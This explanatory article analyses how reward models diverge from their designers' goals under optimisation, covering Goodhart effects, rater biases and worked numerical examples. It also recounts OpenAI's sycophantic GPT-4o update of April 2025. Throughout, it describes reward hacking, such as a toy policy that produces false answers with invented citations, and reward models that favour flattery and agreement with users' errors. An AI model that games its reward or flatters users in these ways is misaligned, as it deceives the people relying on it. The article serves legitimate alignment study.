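# Reward models as proxies: how they diverge from the intended objective, and whether optimising them reduces risk or moves it

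## What is a proxy objective, and what does it mean for it to diverge from the goal?

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. An exam mark is a proxy for learning, and a hospital's waiting times are a proxy for the quality of its care. The true objective is what the designers of a system actually want. AI developers depend on proxies because training requires an enormous number of judgements about how helpful or accurate an answer is, and each one takes a person real effort. In explaining its own practice, OpenAI describes the usual solution, which is to train a second model to predict human judgements, optimise against its predictions, and keep checking what happens to the true objective.

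The checking is necessary because of Goodhart's law, which most people know as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit that reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, both writing in the 1990s. The economist Charles Goodhart's original point was narrower. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped to estimate how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending and steering by interest rates. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but held for narrow money. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the same thing happened in most developed countries,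 and that the relationship almost always broke down worst for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its indicator. He turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes it, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The words "tend to" leave open when the collapse comes and how bad it is.

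### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy is a system's probability distribution over outputs, which for a language model means the probability of each possible answer to a given prompt. The reference policy is the policy before it is optimised against the proxy. A reward is a number attached to an output. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that its outputs receive higher rewards on average.

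A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a backflip has no obvious score, and writing one by hand is awkward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on those predictions while people continued to make new comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip. The neural network is a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs.

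The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable under the formula. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

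This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and its scores must be put on a common scale with anything else before the two are compared. The formula also assumes that judges are almost never wrong when the two scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed that one answer in ten was random.

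The method is much the same for language models. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state into a single number, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Two ways of optimising, and how far they go

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but requires extra computation for every question. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though OpenAI notes that drawing 64 answers also let the system visit many more websites.

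Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it, is the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where β is a constant the developers choose and KL is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For every output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average those logarithms using the new probabilities:

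KL = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π is the optimised policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers a certain question politely half the time and bluntly half the time, and training makes it polite 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. If training made the model always polite, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is larger when the trained behaviour was initially rare. If the model had been polite only 1% of the time, making it always polite would give a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

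For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so moving further from the original model soon requires a very large n. The formula is exact only when every individual output has probability zero, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound. In the polite-or-blunt model, best-of-2 with a proxy that favours politeness yields a polite answer 75% of the time, which is a true divergence of 0.13 nats, compared with 0.19 from the formula.

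KL divergence roughly measures how much optimisation has taken place, and it works best within a single method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to produce comparable effects. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour greatly.

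### Three meanings of "divergence"

People who say that a reward model diverges from the goal may mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. (The "divergence" in KL divergence is something else again, since it compares two policies and involves no goal at all.)

Divergence can mean the reward model's error on a fixed set of outputs. Evaluators collect outputs, get judgements on them, and count how often the reward model agrees. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the judges.

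Another is the proxy gap: the proxy score minus the true score, on a common scale, averaged over the outputs the policy produces. This average moves when the policy moves, even if the reward model stays exactly as it was. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their gap has the opposite sign.)

The last is regret, which is how much lower a policy's true score is than that of the best available policy. Researchers have to choose which policies count as available. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares a policy only with others inside the same KL limit, and expresses the loss as a fraction of the range between the best and worst true scores among them.

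Calculating either the proxy gap or regret requires a true score, which nobody has in practice. Experimenters therefore use a gold reward, a fixed scorer that stands in for the true objective. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels as proxies.

To see how much the three can differ, suppose a model has four possible answers to a medical question, each scored from 0 to 10.

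| Output | Probability under the reference policy | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and complete | 30% | 8 | 8 |
| B: correct but incomplete | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| C: vague | 29% | 2 | 2 |
| D: false, with invented citations | 1% | 0 | 9 |

This proxy looks accurate when tested on outputs from the reference policy. Its average error is 0.09 points, because it makes a 9-point error one time in a hundred. If a tester draws two answers at random, only about one pair in fifty contains D, and the proxy never misorders any other pair. A policy fully optimised against the proxy produces D every time, with a proxy score of 9 and a true score of 0, so the proxy gap is 9. The best available policy would have produced A every time, so the regret is 8, the largest possible here. The reward model has not changed, and its average error on the original test set is still 0.09.

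The proxy gap and regret are separate quantities too. If a proxy adds 5 points to every true score, the gap is 5 everywhere, but the ranking is still perfect and optimisation does no harm. Conversely, the reference policy in the table has a proxy gap of only 0.09 but a regret of 3.02, because it gives so many mediocre answers. Designers should care about regret, but they can most easily measure accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, policies optimised against reward models of similar accuracy could end up with quite different regret.

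### What can happen to the true score

Best-of-n on the same four answers gives the following averages.

| n | Proxy score | True score | Proxy gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.07 | 4.98 | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 7.34 | 6.98 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 7.92 | 7.23 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 8.47 | 4.20 | 4.27 | 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 8.00 |

At first the true score rises a little more slowly than the proxy score. It stops rising around n = 8, then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues, who measured a similar rise and fall in language models, call this last range overoptimisation. Answer D is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy score through behaviour that fails the true objective. Regret falls between n = 1 and n = 8 even though the proxy gap grows almost eightfold, so a widening gap is a warning but does not by itself show that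 optimisation has done damage.

Not every proxy goes through all of these stages. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case. They consider selecting only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. In the benign case, the proxy becomes less and less informative about differences among the selected outputs, but their average true score keeps rising towards its maximum. This happens, for instance, when the true score and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and the true score varies more than the error. If the two are independent and the true score has three times the variance of the error, each further point of proxy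 score adds about three quarters of a point to the average true score, indefinitely. In their weak case, the average true score stays below a ceiling short of its maximum, and in their strong case it falls towards its minimum, as it does in the table.

These statements describe the limit, and real training stops before reaching it. A proxy that is disastrous at n = 1,000 may work well enough at n = 4, so someone who has only observed it at n = 4 could easily mistake it for the benign kind.

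### Displaced risk, and the same question in finance

Suppose the developers notice answer D, teach the reward model to mark down invented citations, and train again. The new policy stops inventing citations, but perhaps it more often cites real papers that do not support its claims, which the raters rarely check. That would be displaced risk: risk that falls on the measured quantity and rises on one the measure leaves out. If misused citations were just as common before, the developers have made progress by removing one fault without worsening the other. Telling the two situations apart requires measuring misused citations before and after retraining, but by assumption nobody was measuring them. Displacement can also be partial. Removing ten invented citations per thousand answers while adding three misused ones is still a gain if the two do equal harm.

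Wang and colleagues make a related claim that replacing human raters with AI judges "shifts the proxy gap". The policy stops exploiting the raters' habits and starts exploiting the judging model's blind spots. They base this claim on how the method works. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on which set of errors is worse.

Finance has an older version of the problem. A liability is an obligation to make future payments, such as a pension fund's promise to pay a retired teacher an income for life. Nobody knows in advance what the promise will cost, so actuaries calculate its present value by discounting the expected payments at some interest rate. A payment of £100 due in twenty years counts as about £46 today at 4% and about £55 at 3%, so the calculated liability grows when interest rates fall. The fund may want a hedge, a position meant to offset that increase. It can use long-dated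 bonds, because their prices also rise when rates fall. The fund still faces basis risk, the risk that the hedge and the liability move differently. The teacher may live longer than the actuaries expected, or the discount rate may follow the yields on company bonds while the fund holds government bonds.

The calculated value is a proxy in the same sense as a reward model's score. Trustees can see it and regulators ask about it, but the true objective is to pay the teacher every month for perhaps thirty years. Borrowing to buy its bonds can keep a fund's calculated value almost steady while exposing the fund to sudden demands for cash from its lenders, a risk the calculation leaves out.

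## Where does a reward model depart from what its designers want?

A reward model can be wrong before anyone optimises against it. Errors can come from the instructions given to raters, the raters' judgements, the way their labels are merged and the way the scores are fitted. Collecting more labels reduces some of these errors but not others.

### What the instructions leave out

Instructions for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often ask raters to choose the more "helpful" answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal that their interpretations differ.

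More precise criteria are hard to write. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a benchmark for reward models in which every comparison has its own written criterion. The benchmark's developers discarded 23% of their samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific.

Labels can also conflict with a clear instruction. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled preferences guided by Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's model should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The reward model fitted to Gemma's labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

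### What raters notice

Raters in *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, spent about three minutes on each comparison. They had degrees and had passed a qualifying test, yet their average agreement with one another was 67%.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same option in 68% of them. When their original preference was slight, they chose the same option in 17 of 29 comparisons, not much better than chance. The sample is small, but the result led the researchers to test their models only on strong preferences.

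Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' errors often don't cancel out over many raters, as random errors would. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would flip some close verdicts, but the average rating also moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction.

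Raters may also agree because they have all missed the same thing. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two medical answers might split raters evenly because they are equally good, or because one contains a dangerous dose that hardly anyone checks. In the Bradley-Terry model, both splits imply a small difference in quality.

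### Merging people who want different things

Even careful raters want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, raters took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples of these disputes that the researchers read, length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and outright errors in only 14% and 24%. Other disputes arose because the prompt was ambiguous. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described itself as a reliable database and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings.

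Developers commonly train reward models on the majority's choice between two answers, which discards any record of disagreement among raters. One large reward model in the study gave its higher-scoring answer an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that most raters had called a tie, compared with 84% on pairs where no rater opposed the majority. Training on every individual label made the models less confident overall, but they still scored disputed pairs much like undisputed ones.

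A reward model can capture exactly how people's preferences split and still lead a policy away from what its designers want. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer to a question and 40% want a long one. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this split scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so a policy that maximises the score gives everyone the short answer. If the designers wanted each person to get the answer that suits them, the policy fails 40% of people.

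Conflicting labels can also distort what the network learns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when its developers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format.

### Features that accompany good answers

There are few comparisons relative to the range of things a language model can write. The larger of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied has about 12,000 pairs, so a fault that occurs in one pair in a thousand would appear about twelve times. Length, lists and technical vocabulary appear throughout the data, so a reward model can learn from them much more easily.

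Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced biases in reward models from the training data to the finished model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time; when only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, keeping the rest as constant as they could, and compared the reward models' choices with people's. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, in more than half for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, so the figures for individual features are rough. On average, people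 mildly disliked these features when little else changed, so at least part of the fault arose in fitting the reward models and not in the raters' tastes.

Reward models can also favour confident wording over correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

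To test for agreement with the user, they used only questions on which the reward model already gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured the same tendency by generating, for each prompt containing a user's mistake, 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score.

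Reward models can favour long answers too much or too little. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between an answer's length and its score for the oldest model they tested, across a broad benchmark. On school maths problems, several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The bias is hard to correct partly because people do want long answers to some questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

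### Which errors would more comparisons remove?

More labels help with random rating errors, though the number required can be large. Xing derives that identifying the better of two answers 95% of the time takes at least 4 labels if 73% of raters choose the better one, and at least 506 if only 52% do. A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, so it doesn't need 506 labels for each, but the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied have only three to five labels per pair.

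More labels also help with spurious features if they separate the feature from quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always labelled worse, and the reward models then disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. More pairs of the original kind would have repeated the original correlation.

Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share. Shapira and colleagues consider a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, so fitting introduces no error. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreement gets a higher average score than correction exactly when the raters' log-odds of choosing agreement (the logarithm of the probability of choosing agreement divided by the probability of choosing correction) are positive on average. If 60% of raters choose agreement over correction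 in every comparison, the reward model scores agreement 0.41 points higher.

Most raters can prefer agreement on most pairs and correction can still score higher, because the scores depend on the average log-odds across all pairs. Suppose 55% of raters choose agreement on nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do on the tenth, where the user's mistake is glaring. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are −0.11, so correction scores higher overall.

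### Why comparisons alone cannot identify the goal

It's natural to hope that a cleverer method could detect the raters' bias and subtract it. The difficulty is one of identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of raters identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of their comparisons would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Xing shows that this fails once attention varies. In his model,

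log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better A really is, β is how much of that difference the raters notice, and η is a pull towards one answer for unrelated reasons, such as its format or position. With η = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose 60% of raters choose A, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. A may be slightly better, and the raters see this clearly (Δ = 0.4, β = 1). It may be far better, and they barely notice (Δ = 4, β = 0.1). Or it may be worse, but its format appeals to them (Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 1.4). All three cases produce the same 60% split, so collecting more labels would not distinguish them. Xing proves more generally that for any set of true scores, some set of pulls (η) would reproduce the data exactly.

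Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, three answers have true scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, because C's faults are obvious only beside B. The first and third results imply that A should beat C by a wide margin, but only 60% of raters choose it, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero, which puts B first.

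Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, against 2.5% expected by chance. The effect is real but small, and pooling different voters and prompts could also produce it. Its small size is not very reassuring, because the test can't detect a consistent bias. If everyone likes a familiar format, the scores reflect that preference and fit the votes perfectly.

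The proof allows attention and pull to vary freely from pair to pair, but real raters are presumably more regular. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that a slightly wrong model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward, but that mild assumptions keep the two errors in proportion. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that adjusting for rater bias improved reward learning even when the bias was detected imperfectly. Both results depend on knowing something about the raters that their choices don't reveal.

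Some of that knowledge could come from other measurements, such as response time. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other, but response time carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is an open question whether this would work for comparing long written answers.

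### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

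The tests mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on its evaluation datasets and in an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy. No deployment evaluation tracked it either, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched the model.

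The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

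OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal may not have been the main cause. The A/B test's failure is easier to explain, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, so the test shared a bias with the new reward. A larger test would have measured the same bias more precisely. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

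## Why does optimising a proxy widen the gap?

An output can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimisation favours both. Mild optimisation finds mostly good outputs, but stronger optimisation can find more and more overrated ones, depending on how the errors arise. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways the relationship between proxy and goal can break down under optimisation, which they call Goodhart effects. Regressional effects come from random error in the proxy, extremal effects from pushing the proxy to unusual values, causal effects from interfering with the system it measures, and adversarial effects from other people or systems with goals of their own. These effects often occur together, but only some can leave the true score lower than before optimisation began.

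### Regressional effects: selecting for luck

Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The student with the top exam mark is probably very able and probably had a good day, so she will tend to do slightly worse in a resit.

To put a number on this, let V be an output's true score, Z the reward model's error and U = V + Z the proxy score. Suppose V and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution, knowing their sum gives no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. Their expected values must add up to U, so each is half of it:

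E[V given U] = U/2

Best-of-100 sampling selects the output with the highest proxy score from 100 samples. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages about 2.51. The proxy score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's proxy score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. The winner's true score averages half of that, 1.77. With a perfect proxy, it would average 2.51. Selection still improves the true score, and the improvement keeps growing with n, but so does the proxy gap, which was zero before selection and is now 1.77.

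Majka and El-Mhamdi find that their benign case still holds when normally distributed errors are correlated with the true score, although the correlation changes how much the true score rises with each proxy point.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect isn't really Goodhart's law. This seems fair in the normal case, because the highest-scoring output is still the best choice available, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct the forecast by halving the winning score.

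### When the error has a heavy tail

The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. Suppose instead that Z follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible. An error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 outputs, compared with less than once in 10²³ under the normal distribution. The winner's average true score for different values of n is as follows.

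| n | Perfect proxy | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

The last column falls because, as n grows, the winner's proxy score rises into a range where heavy-tailed errors make nearly every candidate an ordinary output that the reward model has badly overrated. For example, an output could reach a proxy score of 10 with a true score of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true score of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the first combination is about 70 billion times more likely, because two moderately unusual values are far more probable than one extremely unusual value. With the heavy-tailed error, the second is about 18,000 times more likely. At n = 10, the two kinds of error are still almost indistinguishable.

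*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves a general version. If the error is independent of the true score, is heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true score, the average true score of the selected outputs returns to its level without selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* counts this result as catastrophic because it is no better than not selecting.

When the proxy's errors are independent of the true score, though, selection can stop favouring good outputs but can't start favouring bad ones. For any given error, an output with a higher true score also has a higher proxy score, so it is at least as likely to be selected.

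El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider several combinations of distributions for the true score and the proxy's error. When the true score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average true score rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, and the average true score rises and then falls back to its unoptimised level, but not below it. When both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the true score has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

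They also suggest, as a rough warning for heavy-tailed errors, that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive even if the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their examples, where the true score also had a heavy tail, the harm began only at about the top one in four million. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs is therefore little help in deciding when to stop optimising.

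Optimisation stays harmless here only if the reward model's largest errors are rarer than equally large true scores. This is hard to check because testers see these extreme outputs least often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that developers cannot rely on a KL penalty to solve the problem.

### Extremal effects: when bad outputs attract the largest errors

Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This can happen because a simplified model fits ordinary cases well but fails elsewhere, or because conditions really change. Their example is an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it, so its readings predict storm damage well except in the worst storms.

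Extremal effects can drive the true score below its starting point, because the error can now depend on quality. Suppose true scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model scores every answer perfectly unless its true score is below −1. On those bad answers, about 16% of the total, it makes normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. These might be technical answers that raters could not check. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have no heavy tail. Among answers with a proxy score above 2, the average true score is about 1.5, up from 0 across all answers. Above 3, it is about 0.5. Above 5, it is about −1.3, because true scores that high are so rare that bad answers with large positive errors are hundreds of times more common.

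El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a proxy can drive the average true score down without limit. In their example, the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the true score, but its tail gets heavier as the true score gets worse. A developer who checked the mean and variance of the reward model's error separately for good and bad outputs would not detect the problem.

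When a reward model's error is linked to output quality, lighter tails in the error don't necessarily help. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, large errors occur mainly on outputs with low true scores, and the average true score falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Whether optimisation is harmless therefore depends on where the errors occur as well as how large they are. The outputs that the reward model overrates most must not be the bad ones.

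### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A reward model might measure everything it covers perfectly and still lead to a loss because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose proxy covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The system can raise its score by reducing the attributes the proxy omits, and the proxy gives it no reason to preserve them.

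Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true score is the sum of all four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Diversity, like engagement quality, would be costly to measure, and well-being would be extremely hard to measure.

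Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being but low revenue and engagement. Suppose also that it changes these attributes in matching pairs and that none can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

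At first the trade raises the true score, because revenue and engagement were neglected and a small sacrifice of diversity greatly increases both. The true score peaks when all four are equal. By the time the proxy reaches 14, the true score has fallen back to its starting value, and gaining the last 1% of proxy score takes it well below that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. It assumes that the true score rises with every attribute, that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and that the system keeps optimising until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. It also assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with a true score of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u.) Under these conditions, if at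 least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the true score below any given level. The result doesn't depend on the optimisation method. In the table, the loss stops at 14.14 only because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero.

The condition about large changes holds, for example, when the benefit of further increasing each attribute shrinks towards nothing but the resources needed to do so don't, and when the attributes contribute separately to both the true score and the total resources used. This is plausible for a recommender system with a fixed number of slots, but less obvious for a language model, which can get better at spelling without becoming less honest. The theorem also describes the limit of optimisation, and in the table a system that stopped at a proxy score of 10 would have done as well as possible.

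There are two proposed remedies, which can also be combined. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that any gain in proxy score is a gain in true score. But the system must then protect a large and perhaps unknown set of attributes, which may leave little room for improvement. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no spare resources, so the system can't improve anything.

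The designer can also keep updating the proxy. If a system might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to turn the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces one attribute only to increase another. They compare attributes by sensitivity, the true score gained per unit of resources spent. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in it are guaranteed to raise the true score. The designer reselects these attributes as the sensitivities change, and the system must move slowly enough for the designer to react. In the table, revenue and engagement start out seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes. All four become equally sensitive at the peak, which is when the designer should stop.

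Combining the two ideas works even better. If the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, the other attributes stay fixed, and the designer keeps updating the proxy, the process converges on the best possible state. But to do this, the designer has to know how much every attribute matters at each moment, including attributes like well-being that are extremely hard to measure.

### Where the turning point comes

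*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains geometrically why the true score can rise and then fall during training. It studies tasks described as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the reward for that action in that state, then adding the results, gives the policy's total reward.

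Each list of frequencies is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is the direction in that space in which the reward increases fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the shape. After that, the policy can only move along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

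In a two-dimensional version, the designers want a walker to go north, but they instruct her to go as far north-east as possible. This works well at first, because walking north-east also takes her north. Then she meets a fence running roughly east-south-east. Following it still takes her further in the north-east direction, because she gains more to the east than she loses to the north, so the same instructions now take her further south with every step.

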